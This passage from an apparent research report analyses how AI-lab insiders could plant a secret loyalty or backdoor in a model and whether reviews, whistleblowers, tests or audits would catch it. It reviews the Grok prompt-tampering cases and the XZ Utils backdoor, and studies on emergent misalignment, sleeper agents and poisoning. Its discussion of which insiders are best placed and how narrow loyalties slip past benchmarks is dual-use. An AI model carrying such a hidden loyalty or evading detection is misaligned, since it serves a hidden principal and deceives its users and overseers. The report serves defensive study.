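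Hagen's most useful criticism of Grimes for an assessor is that a leak does not always end a conspiracy, as Grimes assumed it would. Several people had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did in 2013. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described his employer's cooperation with the agency, but little came of it. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before succeeding in 1972, and Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's laboratory. An engineer who suspects a secret loyalty would face the same difficulty unless he could point to a tamper-proof record of the model's training.

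Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who argues that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators. They worked for the institutions concerned and discovered what others were doing. If that pattern holds at AI laboratories, the people most likely to expose a plot are colleagues outside it who can see the evidence, so an insider could fail even with completely loyal accomplices.

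### How insiders differ by role

An insider would need access to the model, a plausible explanation for what they are doing (their cover), and enough authority to deal with objections. Few have all three. The table describes typical roles, though job titles and permissions vary between companies.

| Role | Access | Cover | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | Works directly with data, code or weights, often in one part of the process | Routine work attracts little attention | Very little; cannot waive a review or silence a colleague |
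| Post-training lead | Has wide access to the data and methods that shape the model's conduct | Trying new data and training methods is part of the job | Directs one team but not the evaluators or security staff |
| Security administrator | Controls permissions and may manage logs, but seldom trains models | Has routine reasons to enter many systems | Can grant access but has little say over training |
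| Chief executive | Can demand almost any access but rarely does technical work | Can describe an unusual request as a business need | Can give orders, reassign staff and influence reviews |

A junior engineer may be able to make a small change without an accomplice, but would have no good explanation if someone asked about it. A security administrator might be more useful as an accomplice than as the main plotter, because controlling permissions takes different skills from shaping a model's behaviour. A laboratory should therefore not let the people who maintain its logs also approve changes to its models.

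Unlike a junior engineer, a chief executive can answer almost any question, but unless he has AI systems that will do the work, he must give orders to people who understand them and could become witnesses. Davidson and colleagues argue that employees would struggle to stop a determined executive. He could demand unmonitored access to the best models on the grounds that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and he could direct more computing power to his own projects. Banerjee makes a similar point about senior technical leaders, who have much of the executive's cover as well as direct access to the training systems.

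Davidson's first choice for the insider was someone on the staff who run the final stages of training, because they give the model its personality and goals. As long as humans still do most of the technical work, a post-training lead seems the best-placed single insider. He understands the task and can explain away much of what his colleagues see. But he doesn't control the evaluators or the security staff, so a laboratory with independent departments has a reasonable chance of catching him. Those departments would be less independent if the chief executive backed him, because they report to the chief executive.

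### Reviews, approvals and whistleblowing in 2026

Code review, in which a second engineer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared software, is common practice in the software industry. It can be a strong defence against an insider who needs to make many changes. If a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of questioning each suspicious change, and the reviews are independent, one change gets through 70 per cent of the time, but five all get through only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

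A few lines of code are much easier to review than thousands of training examples. A change that adds a dataset may be only one line long, so approving it provides little assurance unless somebody has also checked the data. The volume of code is also growing. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. If a reviewer relies on another AI system to read such code, the review is only as independent as that system.

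Banerjee and Aarne recommend that, at a minimum, two people approve any change to datasets or data filters and any model release. They also recommend logging who authorised what. They warn that many such measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. In May 2026 Banerjee was not confident that the laboratories had the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It proposes that companies describe their insider defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. That is sensible, but the public then cannot tell whether a laboratory enforces two-person approval or who can waive it.

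An executive who can waive the two-person rule, or choose the second person, needs only one compliant subordinate. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore urges developers to adopt "zero-trust" controls, which check every request for access to the training process, and to apply them to executives too.

Employees who find evidence also need somewhere safe to take it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses, which is important if the suspect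 is the chief executive.

The Act's special protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data engineer who notices something strange might have to rely on more general employment law. The Act also defines catastrophic risk by large-scale harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A witness who has found only a suspicious dataset may struggle to show that it could lead to harm on that scale.

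General whistleblower laws often protect people who report a suspected crime, but it isn't always clear that planting a secret loyalty is a crime. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US law on economic espionage clearly applies if the insider works for a foreign government. They think other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using access they were entitled to. An engineer who suspects their own chief executive may therefore be unable to say which law the executive has broken.

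### When team size protects

A large team offers the most protection against a broad loyalty planted by someone without much authority. If specialists are right that a broad loyalty would take a lot of training, the insider would probably need repeated experiments, computing time and data, and each of these would give colleagues a chance to ask questions. A narrow loyalty needs less training, so the number of people in a position to notice it could be closer to three than to 100, even at a company with thousands of employees.

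Against a senior insider, the way a laboratory divides its witnesses matters more than how many it has. In the earlier example, 100 witnesses trusted one manager and had a 50 per cent chance of staying silent. Suppose instead that they belong to four groups of 25, each with its own manager, and that each manager separately has a 50 per cent chance of reassuring his group. If witnesses who are not reassured still report with probability 10 per cent, the chance that all four groups stay silent is about 8 per cent:

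(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁵)⁴ ≈ 8%

The laboratory gains this protection without hiring anyone, but a chief executive could undo it because he stands above all four managers. If the managers all accept his explanation and pass it on, the chance that nobody speaks up returns to 50 per cent or more, unless some of the witnesses are willing to go to a board member, regulator or journalist he doesn't control.

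## What known cases of insider tampering show

The reporting formula depends on how many people would recognise tampering and how likely each is to speak up. The figures for both have so far been invented, but real incidents provide some evidence. In several documented cases, an employee or trusted contributor altered an AI product, a training run or widely used software without permission, and somebody noticed. Nobody has shown that any of these people trained a hidden loyalty into a model's weights. The closest incidents involved xAI's chatbot, Grok.

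### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users don't normally see it, though some companies publish theirs. An employee can change it in minutes without retraining the model or changing its weights.

In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, users of X found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had played no part. According to eWeek, he also said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the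 change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

If this account is right, the employee tried to shield the company's owner from criticism without being told to. An assessor who looks only for people acting on a principal's orders would miss someone like this. The instruction was also weak, since Walls briefly got Grok to criticise both men while it was in force.

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked it. The change lasted less than two days. Late on 15 May, xAI announced that it had investigated and reversed an "unauthorized modification". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its code review for prompts. Gizmodo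 remarked that xAI gave the exact time of the change but avoided the wording one would expect if an employee had made it. Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee, and xAI's promise of new checks on what its employees could modify also suggests that an employee was responsible.

xAI then published Grok's system prompts. Even so, the effects of the change were hard to pin down. When Grok later questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, xAI did not at first clarify whether the same change was responsible, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

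In February, xAI's reviewers missed the change, so the company needed more careful review. In May, somebody bypassed the reviewers, which called for a technical block that nobody could skip. Both failures happened within three months at one company, and both involved the prompt, the part of the system that is easiest to read. They are weaker evidence about tampering with training, because companies revise prompts often and in a hurry, and may guard their weights more strictly.

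### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's views. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard first documented the behaviour. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial subjects.

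The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". But another user who asked the same question saw Grok look for its own earlier statements instead, then answer "Palestine".

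Willison looked for an instruction that would explain the searches, but Grok repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own. His guess was supported by Grok's response when he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported. It ran several searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments on each side. A model trained to promote Musk's position could be expected to do so in reply to either question.

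On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said a fix to the underlying model was "in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). The new line counteracted the tendency, which remained in the weights until xAI retrained the model.

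The favouritism was probably unintended. It appeared in the model's displayed reasoning, it depended on a small change of wording, and xAI's explanation fits what outsiders saw. But xAI was investigating itself, and no outsider could check the model's training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the finding as a reason to take the danger seriously, although by its definition Grok 4 had a secret loyalty only if someone caused the behaviour on purpose. A tamper-proof record of the training could have shown whether anyone did.

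The February and May changes were deliberate but affected only the prompt, whereas Grok 4's deference to Musk came from the weights and was apparently an accident. A secret loyalty would be both deliberate and in the weights, and it would be harder to discover and correct than either of those. Anyone who obtained the February prompt could read the offending sentence, and xAI could delete it at once. People have to infer a disposition in the weights from the model's behaviour, and the company has to retrain the model to remove it.

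### Disrupted training and deleted models in China

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has accused an intern of tampering with code in June and July 2024 and disrupting a research project's model training (TechNode, 2024). The company alleges that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, did so because he was unhappy with how his team, which worked on commercialisation technology, shared out its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Tian has repeatedly denied the allegations.

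The scale of the damage is also disputed. Rumours on Chinese social media said it involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated and said that its official projects and commercial business had not suffered (Chen, 2024, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). Neither Chen nor TechNode explains how the company discovered the interference.

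Tian was an intern, but he was also a capable researcher. Yicai reported that a paper with him as first author, from the same ByteDance department and Peking University, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If the allegations are true, someone with little formal authority had the skill and access to affect a training project for weeks.

A criminal case in Beijing has gone further, and a higher court upheld the conviction. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an algorithm engineer, surnamed Wang, who worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In July and August 2024 the company told his department three times to move its files to other servers, after which the department would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the notices. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his account, which still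 worked, started deleting another department's files and went home. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion after 17 hours. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models that its AI games department had built over several years.

Wang said he thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run models on his employer's computers, and concluded that he was making room for those models. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation.

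Both cases show that employees sometimes misuse their access to training systems, even for petty reasons. They are much weaker evidence on whether an insider could plant a loyalty. Almost any serious fault will spoil a training run, but planting a loyalty requires the run to succeed and also produce one particular disposition. Colleagues also soon notice sabotage, because their files go missing or a model isn't learning. The more useful finding for a defender is that Wang's account still worked a month after his department should have left the servers. Someone who wanted to alter the data quietly would have had the same access.

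### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of patient, concealed tampering comes from ordinary software. In early 2024, one of the volunteer maintainers of XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, planted a backdoor in two releases. The maintainer was known as Jia Tan, which *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) calls a probable alias for one or more unknown people. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely, and could have given unauthorised people access to affected machines. TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack* reports that the maintainer compromised the project over two years.

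Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of something else. For some weeks he had seen odd symptoms, including errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory and logins that used too much processing time. He found that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first assumed that someone had tampered with the version packaged for Debian, a family of Linux systems, but later realised that the tampering was in the original project. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the affected releases had reached few systems, most of them running pre-release software.

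Freund thought it possible that someone had broken into the maintainer's computer, but less likely, because the maintainer had taken part in discussions about supposed fixes for the errors. If the maintainer was responsible, an outsider had spent years becoming an insider. A laboratory that judges staff by their record of good work would have trouble detecting such a person, because the good work was real.

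Sceptics can take some comfort from how the case ended. A very careful attacker made a mistake that caused a half-second delay, and one engineer, who said he was not a security researcher, traced it to its source. Once he was suspicious, he could compare the affected library with a clean one, examine its instructions and publish an account that anyone could check.

Much of this would not apply to a language model. The backdoor slowed logins because it made the computer do extra work. In a typical language model, the computation needed for each word depends on the model's size and design and hardly at all on the values of its weights, so a loyalty trained into those weights would not necessarily slow the model down. A loyal model might still take longer if it reasoned more before answering. An engineer who suspected tampering also could not read the weights as Freund read the code.

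### Theft and spying

Cases of theft and spying by insiders at AI companies don't show how plausible tampering is, though news reports often group them with tampering. A thief copies a model or design and leaves the original unchanged, so the theft doesn't expose people using the original to a planted loyalty.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involved theft. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files concerned the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence. In September 2026 the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison.

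In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over alleged spying. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September and traced it to the employee with the help of its own models. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. In November 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that he had pleaded not guilty.

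These cases are relevant to motive and access. They suggest that background checks don't exclude everyone willing to act against an employer, and Ding's shows that misconduct can continue for many months. But they aren't useful for estimating how often colleagues notice an altered model, because no one has alleged that a model was altered in either case.

### Who noticed

Outsiders reported the problem in all three Grok incidents and in the XZ Utils case. Staff caught the Beijing deletion, but only after most of the harm was done. No reviewer stopped any of these changes before it took effect.

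That record supports the sceptics in one respect, because a deployed model has millions of users who might notice and report tampering. If a million people see an altered answer and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of recognising it and making it public, the chance that nobody does is less than 0.01 per cent. The May 2025 change to Grok was of this kind, because it publicly spoiled answers to unrelated questions.

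A narrow loyalty would reach far fewer people. If only 20 port authorities received a corrupted comparison of bids, and each had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the loyalty, there would be a 99.98 per cent chance of it staying secret. Each authority's chance of recognising it might be even lower, because a slightly generous score for one bidder looks less strange than an irrelevant remark about South Africa.

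### Why discovered cases cannot give a detection rate

Like Grimes's three scandals, these cases are known only because somebody exposed them. This selection effect limits what an assessor can infer from them. The number of public cases depends on three quantities:

public cases = attempts × share discovered × share of discoveries made public

The number of public cases alone doesn't show how many attempts were made. Ten public cases could come from ten attempts if all were discovered and announced, from 100 if 20 per cent were discovered and half of those became public, or from 1,000 if 2 per cent were discovered and, again, half of those became public.

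Companies keep some discoveries to themselves, at least for a time. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the incident publicly only after rumours spread in October. Prosecutors publicised the Beijing deletion almost two years after it happened. Laboratories may therefore catch more tampering than outsiders know about, which would mean their defences are better than they appear from the public record.

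The record also overrepresents conspicuous tampering. If insiders made 10 crude changes, each with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, and 100 subtle ones, each with a 5 per cent chance, people would on average find nine crude changes and five subtle ones. Crude tampering would then make up 64 per cent of the known cases but only 9 per cent of the attempts, so someone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that most insider tampering is crude.

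The known cases are also misleading about how long tampering can go undetected. The Grok changes lasted days and the XZ backdoor lasted weeks, but a change that takes ten years to find would not be on the list yet.

The lack of a confirmed secret loyalty in a frontier model is therefore only mildly reassuring. If insiders had planted three, each with a 20 per cent chance of coming to light by now, there would still be a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) that the public had heard of none. A laboratory can learn more about its own defences by having authorised staff plant alterations in test models and counting how many their colleagues find, as some formal audits do.

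The table covers the tampering cases described above and Grok 4's apparently unintended favouritism. Other cases may be known inside companies or reported elsewhere.

| Case | Who acted, and with what access | What changed | How long it lasted | Who noticed, and by what sign | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | An xAI employee who could edit the system prompt | An instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | About a week at most | Users, who read the prompt | Yes, though xAI called it a misguided attempt to help |
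| Grok on X, May 2025 | Someone, apparently an xAI employee, who got around prompt review | An instruction about a political topic | Less than two days | Users, who received irrelevant answers | Yes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Nobody identified | A tendency in the weights to consult Musk's views | At least four days before xAI changed the prompt | Users, who saw the searches in its displayed reasoning | Probably not |
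| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern with access to training code (he denies it) | Code for a research project's model training | June and July, according to the company | Not reported | Yes, according to the company |
| Beijing company, 2024 | An engineer whose old account still worked | 89 terabytes of models and data, deleted | 17 hours | Maintenance staff, who saw a system fault | Yes, the court found |
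| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted volunteer maintainer who could publish releases | A backdoor in two releases | Several weeks, after long preparation | An outside developer, who noticed slow logins and memory errors | Yes |

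## Whether a loyalty would take hold without visible changes in the model

Nobody can read a loyalty in a model's weights the way users read Grok's prompt, so anyone trying to detect one must look for changes in the model's capabilities or behaviour. Sceptics expect such changes because training seldom alters one disposition without affecting anything else.

Sceptics point to several ways the attempt could go wrong. The model might learn something broader than the insider intended. Colleagues will keep training it, which might weaken the loyalty. Planting the loyalty might also reduce the model's measured ability. Experiments support the sceptics most on unintended learning and least on lost ability.

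### Narrow training with broad effects

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each request was answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Models trained on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

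Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it wasn't limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and in every field the advice caused more misalignment than the flawed code did. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced the effect by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

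Costa and Vicente (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) repeated the code experiment on two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
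| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on flawed code lowered the score sharply in all four models. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered it in the Qwen models, so part of their decline may come from fine-tuning itself and not from the flaws.

Other experiments found effects of similar size with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside the subject of their training, with eight answers to each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5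 per cent after bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent after bad sports advice. The two studies define misalignment differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

A simple test would be enough to notice effects this large. If 26.8 per cent of a model's answers to such questions are misaligned, a tester who asks ten of them has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.732¹⁰).

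The usual explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from them. Someone who hands over flawed code without a warning behaves more like a malicious or sarcastic character than a competent assistant. Training on such examples therefore strengthens that character, along with its other habits. Wang and colleagues found support for this account in a pattern of internal activity they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

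An insider who trains a model to perform one small act of favouritism risks giving it an obviously unpleasant character. He may not be able to prevent this by adjusting the training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how fast a model learned from risky financial advice, hoping to find a version that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The speed made no meaningful difference. They tested only one model and one dataset, so their result doesn't rule out other ways of containing the effect.

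A loyalty can also spread beyond its intended beneficiary without making the model generally malicious. One version of Lamerton and Roger's model acted on behalf of the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly when that politician resembled the intended one. It had apparently learned to support a political camp. A principal might not mind this, but testers would have more chances to notice a loyalty to a whole camp.

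### Why an insider might avoid these side effects

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained models on answers that were plainly bad for the user, but a loyalty could be subtler. A model might score one shipping firm's bid slightly too high, much as a biased official would, and nobody knows which other habits it would pick up from training on such examples. Even training on overtly harmful examples doesn't always change a model's other behavior. The main versions of Lamerton and Roger's models answered ordinary requests almost as they had before.

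The kind of text matters too, in ways researchers can't yet predict. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for material related to misaligned characters and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Zhang and colleagues, however, did produce it with human-written answers from an online chemistry forum, and even the answers that users rated highest had some effect. An insider therefore can't be sure of avoiding side effects, and a laboratory can't rely on them to reveal a planted loyalty.

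The misalignment is also uneven. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, so a tester who happened to choose the high-scoring questions might notice little wrong.

The misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on flawed code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. A laboratory's routine training could therefore remove the misalignment before anyone had looked for its cause.

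The most important limit on the sceptics' case is a finding by Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the discoverers of emergent misalignment. Models could behave well on standard questions and still misbehave in contexts that resembled their bad training data, even after later training on good examples. A clean result on standard questions is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's behaviour in unusual settings than about its behaviour on similar questions. A laboratory that can examine a model's internals has some reassurance, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active in some models whose answers still looked entirely normal.

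### Why average scores can stay flat

Ability tests are poor at detecting even drastic changes in conduct. Costa and Vicente gave their models 228 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. None of the four models trained on flawed code showed a statistically detectable loss, although their conduct scores had fallen by 25 to 51 points. Two of them scored about 2.3 points lower on MMLU, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions. *PoisonForge* (2026), a study of planted behaviours in models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights, found that the altered models stayed within one percentage point of the originals on three standard ability tests.

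Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 10,000 questions, ten of which ask it to compare bids for a port contract, and the model gets 90 per cent right on every subject. If an insider then alters the model so that it gets every port question wrong and answers everything else as before, its overall score falls only from 90 to 89.91 per cent.

| | Port questions right | Other questions right | Overall score |
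|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 of 10 | 8,991 of 9,990 | 90.00% |
| Altered model | 0 of 10 | 8,991 of 9,990 | 89.91% |

The model has become useless for comparing port bids, but its overall score has fallen by only 0.09 points. In general,

change in average = share of questions affected × change on those questions

which in this case is 0.001 × 90 = 0.09 points. If the laboratory drew a fresh set of 10,000 equally hard questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.3 points, more than three times as much.

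The example makes the loyalty easier to detect than it would usually be. Most general tests contain no questions about port tenders, so the score would not change at all. A loyal model might also name the right winner in most tenders and bias its answer only in close ones, where a marker would see nothing wrong. The tester could do better by comparing the two models' answers one by one, since nine reversals on a single subject would look suspicious. But routine updates also change many answers, so the tester would need some idea of which subjects to examine.

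A broad loyalty would be easier to notice in a model's average test score than a narrow one. If the alteration affected 20 per cent of the questions and lowered the score on them by 10 points, the average would fall by two points, and engineers would probably want to know why. A broad loyalty could avoid lowering the score only if the model served its principal in ways the test didn't penalise, or behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test.

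### Whether later training would remove it

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that some planted behaviours outlasted standard safety training. That finding looks less general after later work. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tried to replicate it with two Llama models and found that the outcome depended on the model and how it had been trained. Ordinary training on good answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version of the larger model but not from others. Training the larger model to talk like a pirate removed it every time, but it came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One version of the smaller model resisted both treatments, while ordinary training removed the behaviour from three models that other people had built.

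The replicators concluded that a lasting backdoor is probably harder to plant than the 2024 study suggested. However, they sometimes saw a behaviour fade early in the corrective training and then return as the same training continued. A laboratory should therefore be cautious about declaring a model free of backdoors, because a behaviour that has disappeared from tests may only be suppressed.

Preferences planted in pretraining seem to fade more predictably. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues gave small models a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. If that trend continued, a frontier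 model would keep very little of such a preference, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

An insider who acts during post-training avoids some of this erosion because less training follows. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models trained to act safely at this stage kept most of the improvement after further training to be more helpful. Safety is a fairly general disposition, so the result suggests that breadth alone doesn't make a disposition easy to train away. But the later training in that study wasn't meant to remove the safe behaviour, whereas a loyalty would often conflict with training that rewards honest service to users.

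The loyalty might also have to pass from one model to its successors. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers planted a harmless fondness for owls in a model and followed it through ten generations, each of which learned from the one before. The original model expressed the trait in every answer, the first generation in 56 per cent and the tenth in 21 per cent. The untreated model expressed it in none of 300 answers. After the first transfer, which lost much more, each generation kept on average about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate. This happens to match the more optimistic of the two illustrative rates used earlier for a loyalty's survival. But the experiment measured how often a trivial preference appeared, and a loyalty that lost some of its strategy or secrecy at each step could become useless or conspicuous well before it vanished.

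### From simple behaviours to a broad loyalty

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of samples needed to plant a simple behaviour barely grew with model size, up to 13 billion weights. A large model's volume of training data therefore can't be assumed to cancel the effect of a small amount of tampering. In the same experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) has since found that a model's sensitivity to bad pretraining data depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed, so the number of samples needed probably varies across models and stages of training.

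These results don't apply directly to a broad, strategic loyalty. The number of samples needed to teach a model one fixed reaction is a poor guide to the number needed to teach it to judge what would help its principal and when to do nothing. Even Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty took far more training than a fixed reaction, and it appeared less reliably when an automated auditor improvised the conversations.

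Findings that backdoors persist through training don't transfer easily to broad loyalties either. A backdoor's trigger almost never comes up in ordinary training, so that training doesn't directly penalise the planted response. A broad loyalty would affect many ordinary tasks, and training would tend to weaken it whenever it made an answer worse for the user. The model could avoid this by recognising that it was in training and hiding the loyalty until afterwards, but no sleeper-agent experiment has demonstrated that degree of planning.

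The insider would also struggle to check whether the loyalty had taken hold. He could test a backdoor by supplying the trigger once, but to test for broad loyalty he would have to observe the model in many different situations. If he skipped these checks, he would be relying on a model that might serve the wrong person or expose him.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have produced a broad, strategic secret loyalty in a frontier model, so the question Kwon and colleagues left open in May remains unresolved. This absence is weaker evidence against feasibility than it may seem, because few groups have tried, outsiders can't freely retrain the leading models, and a laboratory that succeeded might not publish the result.

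Emergent misalignment gives some support to the view that a broad loyalty would be easy to train, because it shows that a modest amount of narrow data can bring out a whole character that the model could already play. Pretraining data is full of descriptions of lobbyists, propagandists and employees with private agendas, so a character who hides a loyalty could be among those the model can play.

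But the characters that emerged in these experiments were mostly crude villains who gave themselves away, and a secret loyalty has to stay hidden. Costa and Vicente also found that fine-tuning made models worse at staying in character. They asked models to answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes as 100 different people, ten times each, and measured how consistent the repeated answers were. Consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on flawed code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code. Answering a questionnaire is very different from months of covert work, and a skilled post-training team would train a model more carefully. Even so, an insider who wants a broad loyalty needs a model that plays one difficult part consistently, and the brief fine-tuning in these experiments made models less able to do that.

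## Whether tests, audits and training records would reveal it

An insider who successfully planted a loyalty would still have to get the model past the laboratory's checks. Examiners differ mainly in what they can observe. Some see only scores or conversations, while others can inspect the model's internal activity, its training text, or its weights.

| Examination | What the examiner observes | What a loyalty would have to look like to be caught |
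|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Scores on questions with known answers | It makes the model noticeably worse at something in the test |
| Behavioural test | Answers in a prepared set of situations | It shows in those situations, and the marker recognises it as a fault |
| Alignment audit | Whatever the auditor thinks of asking, sometimes with extra tools | It leaves a clue that the auditor can follow up |
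| Analysis of internals | Patterns of activity while the model works | It produces an unusual pattern on the inputs the examiner tries |
| Review of training data | The recorded examples the model learned from | It came from recorded examples that look wrong to a reader |
| Comparison of weights | Differences from a trusted earlier copy | It came from a substituted file, or from an edit unlike ordinary training |

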